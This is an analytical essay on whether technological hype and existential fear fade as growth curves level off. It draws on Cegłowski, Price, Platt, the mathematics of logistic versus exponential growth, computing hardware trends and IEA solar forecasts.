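# Do Hype and Existential Fear Fade When a Technology Stops Growing? Sigmoid and Exponential Curves in Forecasting

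## The claim and the growth curves behind it

Many technologies improve or spread at a steady percentage rate for some decades and then level off, so a graph of their progress is S-shaped. Some writers think that the grandest expectations for a technology, both utopian and apocalyptic, belong to the steep part of that curve and fade once it flattens. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, argued this view in full at a design conference in September 2014 and published the talk as *Web Design* (2014) on his site, Idle Words. The talk centers on an imagined Boeing engineer in 1965.

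The engineer was born at about the time of the first powered flights. By his middle age, airliners had gone from 170 km/h to nearly 1,000 km/h, astronauts were in orbit, and Boeing had put its best people on a supersonic passenger plane. He could have imagined that fifty years later the world would be a radioactive wasteland, since many people expected the Cold War to end in disaster. Otherwise, he would have expected moon bases, atomic aeroplanes and routine supersonic flight between any two cities. Neither happened, and the most advanced airliner of 2014, the Boeing 787, has much the same layout as the Boeing 707 of the 1950s and flies slower.

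Cegłowski first points to cost, since each gain in speed required more exotic materials and more fuel. Supersonic planes also had unexpected side effects, such as sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer. And the existing planes were good enough, because very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours when they could do it in six. This last reason seems to matter most. Engineers did build aircraft that flew at three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers for 25 years, so customers and governments set the limit on airliners, not physics.

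He then applied the same reasoning to computers. Exponential growth had defined the industry since the transistor (Moore's law is the famous case), but most buyers already had as much speed and storage as they wanted. He predicted that the Internet of 2060 would look recognisably like that of 2014. He called the mental habits left over from the long boom an "exponential hangover". When a quantity keeps doubling, each new term is about as large as all the earlier ones combined (1, 2, 4 and 8 make 15, and the next term is 16), so anyone who works in such a field has some reason to treat the present as nearly obsolete and the next thing as all that matters. Cegłowski described the resulting mood as excitement mixed with hopelessness and dread.

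The mood is most extreme in what he called the third vision of the web. Its believers see the Internet as the first step toward neural implants, sentient computers and the Singularity, when progress becomes so fast that all of humanity's present problems disappear. He complained that some of the most powerful people in the industry think "we're walking a tightrope between existential risk and immortality", and his main example was Elon Musk's warnings about AI. He compared their picture of the future to the hockey-stick graph of transport speeds in the engineer's day, which showed interstellar travel arriving by 2010.

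The parable is a looser argument about fear than it appears, because the engineer's two expectations came from different curves. The engineer expected moon bases by extrapolating travel speed, which then stopped rising. The expected wasteland depended on bombs and superpowers, and the flattening of airliner speeds affected neither. Cegłowski also never says outright that existential fear fades because growth slows. He presents a failed hope alongside a fear and links both to the steep part of the graph. Boing Boing's *After a rush, aviation stopped "progressing"* summarised the talk in 2015 and included the planes, the "good enough" computers and the relief for web designers, but omitted immortality and extinction.

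### Older versions of the view

The idea is much older than the talk. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, had counted scientists and scientific papers back to the time of Newton. Price (1965) reported in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that both had doubled every 10 to 15 years for nearly three centuries, growing a little under a millionfold. He also reported that since about 1950 the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had fallen further and further short of that trend, and he took this as a sign that growth was approaching a ceiling. *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the later edition of his best-known book, emphasizes the levelling off more than the exponential growth before it.

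John R. Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, applied Price's curve to particle accelerators, computers, communications, travel, weapons, disease and population. In *The Step to Man*, published in *Science* in the year of Cegłowski's engineer, Platt (1965) judged that most of these were near or past the middle of their S-curves. He wrote of the acceleration of travel that "it is finished". Civilians could already reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day, and he argued that a cut to six hours, or to one, would never again make as great a difference. Platt made this "good enough" argument during the boom, 49 years before Cegłowski's talk, so the levelling off was at least foreseeable in 1965.

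Platt also tied hope and fear to the steep part of the curve. He compared the age to the shock wave in front of a supersonic wing and thought that once it had passed, life might become "psychologically and socially calmer" than at any earlier time in the century. *What We Must Do* (Platt, 1969), a second article in the same journal, expresses both moods almost at once, describing "incredible potentialities for all mankind" for a species that might not survive the next ten years.

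However, Platt and Cegłowski disagree sharply about whether the fear was justified. Platt observed that every year or two some crisis carried a small chance of nuclear war. Some people put humanity's "half-life" under those conditions at 10 to 20 years, which works out at roughly a 3 to 7 per cent chance of destruction each year. Platt admitted that nobody could test such a number, but he argued that the situation could not last, because either war would come or governments would agree on controls. If they agreed on controls, terror would decline after the steep phase because fear had led people to remove the danger, so the decline would not suggest that they should have been less afraid.

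### Exponential and logistic growth

The word "growth" hides several things here, and the formulas help to separate them. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time:

dN/dt = rN

N is the quantity that grows, such as the number of users or a speed in km/h, and t is time. The term dN/dt is the rate at which N changes, so with time in years it is the gain per year. The constant r is the growth rate, which Memorial University's *Logistic growth*, a teaching page on population biology, likens to a rate of compound interest on N. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting value. N doubles every 0.69/r years, or about every seven years when r = 0.1.

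Nothing in this equation ever slows the growth down, whereas real processes tend to use something up. In an epidemic, to take an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay of 2026, each patient infects others and total cases shoot up until hardly anyone remains to infect. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst worked out the standard way to describe this in the 1830s. His logistic equation adds one factor:

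dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling that N approaches, which biologists call the carrying capacity. The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unused. While N is tiny compared with K, this term is close to 1 and growth is very nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the term shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. The solution is N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when N grows fastest. On a logistic curve, N is exactly half of K at that point.

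The logistic is the standard example of a sigmoid. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with these curves, defines a sigmoid as any curve that starts near zero, grows faster and faster up to an inflection point, and then slows down towards a limit. The inflection point is not always halfway to the limit. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, distinguishes symmetric curves like the logistic from asymmetric ones like the Gompertz curve, whose inflection point comes earlier, at about 37 per cent of the limit. A technology that follows a Gompertz curve still has most of its growth ahead when its yearly gains begin to shrink.

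The table below shows a logistic curve that starts at 1, with r = 0.1 and K = 100. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) uses these values of r and K to illustrate the spread of power technologies. The last column shows an exponential with the same starting level and r.

| Year | Level N | Percentage rate | Gain per year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 24 | 10 | 9.0% | 0.9 | 11 |
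| 35 | 25 | 7.5% | 1.9 | 33 |
| 46 | 50 | 5.0% | 2.5 | 99 |
| 57 | 75 | 2.5% | 1.9 | 297 |
| 68 | 90 | 1.0% | 0.9 | 891 |
| 92 | 99 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9,801 |

For the first 24 years the two curves differ by about a tenth, which is less than the error in many historical series. By year 68 they differ by a factor of ten. To get around this, *Electricity in international comparison* recommends plotting the ratio N/(K − N), which requires already knowing K. On a logistic curve this ratio grows exponentially from beginning to end, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

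### Three readings of "growth"

Someone who says a technology's growth is slowing may be referring to any of the table's middle three columns, which follow quite different patterns.

The percentage rate is r(1 − N/K). *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) shows that it falls linearly as the level, N, rises and reaches zero at the ceiling, K. It is highest at the beginning and has fallen to half of r by the inflection point, N = K/2. The gain per year is the right-hand side of the equation, rN(1 − N/K). It is small at first because N is small, peaks at rK/4 at the inflection point, and is small again near the ceiling because the bracket is small. The level never falls. In an epidemic, for example, daily new infections rise and then drop, while the total number of people who have been infected only goes up.

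If hope and fear follow growth, when they peak depends on how growth is measured. If they follow the percentage rate, they should be strongest when the technology is new, before most people have encountered it, and weaken from then on. If they follow the yearly gain, they should peak in year 46 of the example and be as strong in year 68 as they were in year 24. If they follow the level, meaning what the technology can do, they should never peak, and slower growth gives no reason for them to fade. Anyone free to choose the measure afterwards could fit the theory to almost any history.

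Cegłowski's reasoning draws on more than one reading. His account of the hangover, in which the next step matters as much as the whole past, depends on doubling, and so on the percentage rate. In the example, doubling fails well before the inflection point. When the level is 25, the next seven years add only another 15. If doubling produced the awe and the dread, both should already be fading while yearly gains are still rising. "Good enough", however, refers to the level.

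The choice matters most for weapons. Platt counted an increase of six powers of ten from the "blockbuster" of the early 1940s to the hydrogen bomb a decade or so later, and he thought the increase was over because the biggest bombs were already larger than any military purpose required. Growth had stopped by both the percentage rate and the yearly gain. But he also thought the existing stock could wipe out all life on the planet, and the end of growth did not make that stock any safer. From here on, a technology's growth phase means the period up to its inflection point, in a measure stated beforehand.

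### The argument in premises

The view combines three claims that people can accept or reject separately. The descriptive claim is that hype and existential fear are both high during a technology's growth phase and low after it. Hype here means public expectations of benefit that exceed what the technology delivers in the time expected. Existential fear means the expectation that a technology may end civilisation or the human species, and doesn't include worry about jobs, morals or accidents. The causal claim is that hype and fear fade because growth slows. The evidential claim is that, because such fears have faded before, a present one is probably mistaken.

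Platt comes close to the descriptive claim but would have seen no use for the evidential one. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes on society and industry, describes popular technological doom since 1918 as a series of fears that rose and then faded. He attributes the fading to fatigue, saying that people lose interest when an apocalypse hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years. From this he draws a cautious form of the evidential conclusion. He argues that demand for stories of doom exceeds supply, so readers should insist on a complete argument, but that each prediction still needs to be judged on its technical merits.

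Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Technologies grow exponentially for a time and then level off.
2. While a technology is growing, people form their largest hopes and fears by extrapolating its current growth.
3. When growth slows, the extrapolations lose their force, and the hopes and the fears both fade.
4. Present existential fears about a growing technology are extrapolations of the same kind, so they deserve little weight.

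The claim that technologies level off is nearly impossible to refute, because any trend that has not flattened yet may still do so. Astral Codex Ten concedes that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but objects that this tells nobody when. To be testable, the claim must name a measure and a date or level by which growth should flatten, so that a series that kept doubling past that point would count against it. The claim can also fail if new growth follows the old. A reviewer of Price's book in The New York Review of Books pointed out that a curve at its inflection may start to swing wildly, or may "escalate", so that the old ceiling becomes the floor of a new curve. Airspeed records grew this way through several generations of engine. If each generation flattens while the total keeps climbing, the claim holds for propellers but fails for speed, which is what the engineer of 1965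 was extrapolating. Levelling off is also not always reassuring. Platt calculated that world population, doubling every 40 years, would reach 50 billion by 2120, close to his estimate of the limit of the food supply, in which case the flattening itself would have been a catastrophe.

The premise about extrapolation would be weaker if existential fears arose without rapid growth in a relevant technology, or were absent during such growth. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of technological apocalypse in the decades after 1860, when trains, mass production and electric light were changing daily life in the cities. The fear appeared suddenly after the First World War, which looks more like a response to an event than to a growth curve. But he also reports that people between the wars inferred from the rapid arrival of new weapons that even worse ones would follow, which is the kind of extrapolation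 the premise describes.

A fear that died while its technology was still in its growth phase would count against the idea that hopes and fears fade when growth slows, as would one that stayed strong for decades after the inflection point. A better explanation of the same fading would also count against it. Landau-Taylor offers fatigue, and for the fear of nuclear winter he adds that the end of the Cold War took the subject out of the news. Fatigue is hard to tell apart from slowing growth because the two often take about as long. By Price's rule of thumb, the passage from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling periods, whatever the height of the ceiling. For a quantity that doubles every ten years this is 30 years, about as long as the public is prepared to wait in Landau-Taylor's account. Technologies that grow much faster or slower than this are more informative. A measure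 that doubles every two years should pass through its transition in about six. Fear should collapse within that time if slowing growth is the cause, but last another decade or two if the cause is fatigue.

The conclusion that present fears deserve little weight could be wrong even if everything before it were right. It would fail if a fear had faded while the danger behind it was real, as Platt believed of nuclear war, or if a technology's danger level, the capability at which it could do the feared harm, were below its ceiling. Astral Codex Ten complains that people who invoke sigmoids assume the curve will bend before it reaches that level. Levelling off at K does not prevent a harm that becomes possible at a lower value of N. If the danger level in the example above is 80, the technology reaches it in year 60, fourteen years after the inflection point. By then the yearly gain has dropped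 by a third from its peak, the growth rate is down to 2 percent, and, if the descriptive claim is true, most people have stopped being afraid.

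## Whether technologies level off

A technology's adoption (how many people use it), performance (what the best version can do) and price for a given performance can level off decades apart. The number of electric cars, for example, cannot exceed the number of cars on the road, so *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets the ceiling of its logistic model at the size of the whole car fleet. The distance a car can travel on one charge also has a ceiling, but it depends on chemistry and weight and cannot be found by counting. The price of a kilowatt-hour of battery capacity could halve many times before approaching the cost of the raw materials.

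### Adoption

The first premise is best supported for adoption. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls the S-curve the dominant stylised fact about the use of new technologies and surveys the two main explanations. In epidemic models, lack of information limits adoption, and word of the technology spreads like an infection. In probit models, firms adopt at different times because they differ from one another. In both, growth ends because the technology runs out of potential users.

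Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had remarkably similar shapes. The best fit was a variant of the logistic curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. In *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), the doctoral thesis that contains the study, Wagenvoort reports that a single value of this parameter explains nearly 95 per cent of the variance across technologies. He kept only series that covered a complete S-curve. This selection suits a study of the curve's shape, but it means the data can't show what proportion of technologies level off.

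The S-shape also comes partly from counting users. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* covers about 115 technologies in over 150 countries during the last 200 years, and its first finding is that their spread does not follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively each adopter uses them. For example, the share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the electricity used per home can keep rising. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, similarly warns against treating cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable, as people often do.

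Growth can also stop accelerating long before a market is full. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, found that wind and solar power in individual countries grew erratically, then took off, then accelerated briefly until the acceleration ended at low levels. Tankwa sees S-curves as empirical regularities, not causal mechanisms or universal laws, which seems about right. The number of users nearly always levels off, but we can infer little from this about performance or price.

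### Price

*6.3 Growth Models*, part of the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, describes S-curves as the usual pattern for technological capabilities and Moore's law as an important exception. Exponential improvement looks much more common in prices. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected inflation-adjusted unit costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data for each. For successive past dates, they fitted six proposed laws to the data available by then and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened.

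The generalised Moore's law says that cost falls by a constant percentage per year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacture, says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Of the six laws the study compared, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Computers improved faster than most other products, but the same kinds of curve described both. None of the six laws has a ceiling like the logistic curve's, so the study doesn't show whether a logistic curve would have forecast better.

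The near-tie has a simple explanation, which the economist Devendra Sahal had already suggested. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Suppose that it grows at rate g while cost falls at rate m:

cost = A·e^(−mt) and cumulative production = B·e^(gt), so cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, while under Moore's law it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two laws make the same predictions as long as production grows exponentially, so data from growing markets can't settle which is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecast errors were highly correlated. The predictions diverge once the market fills up. With production growing at 10 per cent a year, cumulative production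 doubles about every seven years. If annual production then stays constant, the next doubling takes ten years, the one after it twenty, and the one after that forty. A ceiling on adoption therefore eventually slows the fall in price under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested exponential cost trends over longer periods. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs were falling at a statistically significant rate. These rates ranged from about 2 per cent a year for milk to about 40 per cent for transistors and nearly 60 per cent for DNA sequencing. For each forecast, they took the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended it for up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

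Their model treats the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the trend and n(t) is the random shock in year t. Because shocks accumulate, a bad year permanently shifts the path. The expected squared error τ years ahead grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. With m = 5, a typical error is about nine times as large after 20 years as after one. The real errors grew at about the predicted pace, but Farmer and Lafond could match the size of those errors only by allowing for good and bad years to come in runs.

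If costs usually stopped falling within a decade or two, these forecasts would have been too optimistic on average. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, which is a weak sign of levelling off, but few series were long enough to test this.

The samples favour technologies that improved steadily, however. Among the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped were crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Coal cost about as much when they wrote as it did in 1890, allowing for inflation, so its price had no growth phase that could end. Most of their series also covered only 15 or 20 years, which is too short to distinguish the early part of a logistic curve from an exponential. A few show longer runs of improvement. The cost of a watt of solar capacity, in 2013 dollars,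 fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, halving 11 times in 57 years.

### Performance

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) compared exponential and logistic curves more directly, as forecasts of performance, in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They recorded the performance of the best commercial product available each year in 25 technologies from six markets, using measures such as lumens per watt for lamps and pixels per square inch for screens. They held back the last five years of data and tried to predict them. The median error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.45 for exponential curves and 0.27 for logistic ones.

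The logistic had a clearly lower error than the exponential, but predicting no change at all did better than both, with an error of 0.24. This is because performance in these markets moved in steps. The researchers estimate that improvements came nearly 20 years apart on average in incandescent lamps and a little over one year apart in magnetic storage. A technology that has not improved for five years may therefore have reached its ceiling, or it may be between steps. A model with irregular steps and waits did best, with an error of 0.20. When the researchers also gave the curves information about each market, such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential and the logistic had nearly equal errors, at 0.30 and 0.31.

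*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the development of AI. A single logistic curve fitted the historical data better than an exponential, and several logistics in succession fitted better still. The paper takes this as a strong refutation of the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. But the comparison only measures how well each curve fits past data, and a succession of logistics can fit more closely because it is more flexible. Nagy and colleagues removed one of their six laws from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

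### One design after another

Still, there is good reason to expect several waves of growth. When a design nears its limit, engineers often switch to another with a higher one, so each design follows an S-curve while the field keeps growing. In Sood and colleagues' data, liquid-crystal displays first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years, then lost it for good in 2001. A design can also level off because firms have moved their money to a rival, so its slowdown may coincide with faster progress in the field.

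Successive S-curves can produce long exponential growth, but they don't make it likely, because the overall trend depends on how high each new ceiling is and how soon it arrives. If each new design has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a new one arrives every 15 years, the trend doubles about every four and a half years, even though each design levels off. If the ceilings rise by equal amounts instead (10, 20, 30 and so on), the trend is a straight line and the percentage growth rate falls. The growth rate also falls if new designs take longer and longer to arrive, even if each still raises the ceiling tenfold.

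Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, thinks the succession of technologies is close to a law. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy over the twentieth century. The curve covered five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time shortened from about three years in the early decades to about one year by 2000. Kurzweil expected flat chips to stop shrinking by around 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) cites a later chart by the investor Steve Jurvetson that covers 120 years. The record is remarkable, but four past transitions don't guarantee that a fifth will come on time.

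Theodore Modis, a physicist who specialises in logistic forecasting, accepts that small S-curves follow one another but argues that together they form a larger one. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential and a logistic to lists of milestones reaching back to the Big Bang. He preferred the logistic, which implied that change was then at about its fastest and would slow afterwards. The fit depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a milestone. Because it puts the turning point at the end of the data, it also has almost no later observations to support it.

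Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy and technology, objects to treating computing as typical. *Moore's Curse* (2015) points out that many of the things modern life depends on, such as turbines, lighting, crops and steel, have improved by roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. This is mostly compatible with the finding by Nagy and colleagues that many technologies improve exponentially, because Smil's complaint is about the rate. At 2 per cent a year, doubling takes 35 years, so someone could easily live through such an exponential trend without noticing any revolution.

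### Computing hardware since 2005

Computing is the best test of these views because it has long records for several measures. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. People have since applied the name "Moore's law" to speed, cost and much else.

Transistor counts have closely followed the 1975 rate of one doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion, which amounts to 26 doublings in 53 years. But the B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, with 104 billion transistors each. Its 2022 predecessor, the H100, had 80 billion on a single piece that was already close to the largest area a lithography machine can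 print at once. The count per piece therefore rose by only 30 per cent in two years. The B200 also draws more power, so some of the growth comes from using more silicon and more electricity.

By contrast, growth in clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, slowed sharply after 2004. Clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years, from 740 kilohertz in Intel's 4004 to 3.8 gigahertz in its fastest Pentium 4 of 2004. In 2025 the fastest desktop processors peaked at about 6 gigahertz, compared with the several hundred they would have reached at the earlier pace.

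Heat explains the stall. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k. Capacitance and voltage both fall by k, and the clock can run k times faster, so power per transistor changes by:

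(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

Since k² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays the same. For three decades chips could become denser and faster without getting much hotter for their size. By about 2005, however, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further, because transistors that switch at lower voltages leak more current. With V fixed, the power per transistor no longer falls, so each doubling of density would have doubled the heat per square centimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising the clock speed.

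Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. AMD and Intel introduced chips with two cores in 2005, and AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192. More cores can't fully replace faster ones because some steps of a program have to wait for others. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from n cores as 1/(s + (1 − s)/n), where s is the share of the work that must run in sequence. If s is 5 per cent, 192 cores make a program only about 18 times faster, and no number of cores could make it more than 20 times faster.

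John Hennessy and David Patterson show the effect in their textbook *Computer Architecture*. The speed of a single processor on standard tests rose by 52 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003, but by only about 3.5 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. Accelerators avoid part of the problem by specialising. A graphics processor has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits images and neural networks because few of their calculations have to happen in sequence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in 2024 that the number of calculations such chips perform per dollar was growing by about 30 per cent a year.

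| Measure | Before about 2005 | In recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor package | Doubled about every 2 years | Still doubling about every 2 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | Doubled about every 2 years | Up 30% from the H100 to the B200 |
| Clock speed | Doubled about every 2.7 years | Nearly flat, at about 6 gigahertz in 2025 |
| Speed of a single processor | Up 52% a year (1986–2003) | Up 3.5% a year (2015–2018) |
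| Calculations per dollar, AI chips | No comparable chips | Up about 30% a year |

The claim that Moore's law has ended is true for clock speed, nearly true for the speed of a single processor, and false for transistors per package. It is disputed for cost per transistor, which was part of Moore's original observation. In Farmer and Lafond's transistor series, that cost fell by about 40 per cent a year over 38 years, but Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, estimated in 2023 that it had hardly fallen since about 2012.

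Epoch AI's figures show that calculations per dollar, Kurzweil's measure, are still growing exponentially, and the switch to accelerators is the kind of succession he described. But growth of 30 per cent a year means a doubling about every two and a half years, whereas Kurzweil reported a doubling every year in 2001 and expected the interval to shrink further. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different kinds of machine and AI chips run faster when software can use less precise numbers. It still counts against the acceleration predicted by his "law of accelerating returns".

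### Limits without dates

No physical quantity can grow for ever, and some of the limits on computing can be calculated. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues used this limit and the losses in real circuits to estimate that conventional silicon processors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than they were then. Efficiency would reach that ceiling in about 16 years if it grew by 40 per cent a year, or in about 38 years if it grew by 15 per cent.

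Even this ceiling applies to only one kind of design. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get below Landauer's limit, although nobody has yet made them competitive. The first premise is therefore safe only as a claim that growth eventually levels off, without a specified ceiling or date. A field can keep improving after each design reaches its limit, as long as engineers keep finding a better one. Computers, for example, continued to improve by other means after clock speeds stopped rising twenty years ago.

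## Whether the levelling off can be predicted

Forecasters can rarely predict where a trend will level off by fitting a logistic curve to its early growth, because the ceiling has almost no effect on the first part of the curve.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, so r = ln 2, or about 0.69. The table compares this exponential with two logistic curves that have the same starting level and r.

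| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years the two logistic curves are only 6 per cent apart, although one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other's. After ten years the exponential is twice as high as the curve with the higher ceiling and eleven times as high as the curve with the lower one.

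If the forecaster somehow knew the starting level and r exactly, a single measurement x in year 3 would be enough to find the ceiling. Rearranging the logistic formula gives:

K = 7x/(8 − x)

When the ceiling is 1,000, the true value of x is 7.94. A measurement 1 per cent too low gives a ceiling of about 410, and a measurement 1 per cent too high puts x above 8, so that the quantity seems to have no ceiling. Forecasters also have to estimate r from the same data, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and an r just 3.5 per cent higher than the exponential's stays within 2 per cent of the exponential for all three years.

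*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, describes predicting a sigmoid as telling apart two exponentials with nearly equal growth rates. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, the percentage growth rate falls only from 99.9 to 99.2 per cent of r, the rate without a ceiling, in the first three years. Enough measurements would eventually reveal the difference if the curve were logistic, but forecasters usually don't know whether it is. An epidemic, for example, would follow a logistic curve exactly only if everyone had the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population.

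*Sigmoids behaving badly*, the later paper version of the post, gives an extreme example in which growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then begins to slow. Before that point, the ceiling has no effect on the measurements, so nobody could work it out even from infinitely many perfect ones. Similarly, the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts, and if they behave differently from everyone else, early sales don't show how many people will eventually buy it.

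### Fits made before the inflection point

Simulations show that the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data even when the curve really is logistic. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* generated sets of 16 noisy points from a curve with a ceiling of 1, then used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find an answer when the points stopped at 12 per cent of the ceiling or at the inflection point. With points up to 88 per cent of the ceiling, its estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95 per cent, from 0.90 to 1.18. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier ran a similar test and recovered the right curve only once the data had begun to level off.

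The blog post's test was harsh because the noise at the bottom of the curve was larger than the quantity itself. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study of some 35,000 fits to simulated data, is more encouraging. One of its results, given in Modis's *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), is that the estimated ceiling is accurate to 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to 10 per cent. But to use this rule, a forecaster must already know that the data cover half of the curve, which is most of what the forecast is meant to find. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, notes that some people trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

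Fitted curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to historical data, warns that every fitting program has this bias and that noisier data make it worse. To compensate, he fits each series several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

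*Sigmoids behaving badly* describes a simulated epidemic in which each forecast placed the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, until the real inflection point arrived. Forecasters made the same mistake with COVID-19. A peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted that the pandemic would peak that October, with about 14 million total infections, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. A forecaster with no opinion about a technology could therefore easily predict a plateau too soon by trusting the software's estimate.

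### Solar forecasts

The best-known forecasts that predicted a plateau too early come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar projections in 13 editions of its *World Energy Outlook* with what countries installed. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017), he found that every edition since 2002 had assumed the industry would hardly grow or would contract. A colleague checked his graph in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* and noticed that the agency raised its starting point each year to match the new data, then projected roughly constant installations from there.

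In early 2016, the IEA projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, according to ScienceAlert. The main scenario in the IEA's 2018 outlook had annual additions declining to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA put actual additions in 2025 at 605 GW (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), which is 12 times the first projection and nearly seven times the second.

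The agency presents these outlooks as scenarios based on government policies, not as forecasts. But its market reports do make forecasts, and they have had the same problem. In May 2021 the IEA raised its six-month-old forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 per cent, as Evans (2021) reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

Astral Codex Ten lists solar among the trends that forecasters expected to level off too soon, and says that deployment grows at the same rate every year. This is about right for total capacity, which grew by an average of 28 per cent a year, from around 305 GW at about the end of 2016 (Business Insider, *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*) to about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025 (PV Tech, *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*, 2026). The 605 GW added in 2025 was also 28 per cent of the previous total. However,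 annual additions rose by only 12 per cent that year (pv magazine USA, *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025*, 2026).

The IEA is again forecasting a plateau in annual solar additions. In November 2026 it predicted almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, over three-quarters of it solar, according to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). That is about 600 GW of solar a year, the same as in 2025. If the agency is right, solar is at its inflection point now, and the growth rate of its total capacity will fall to about 10 per cent by 2031.

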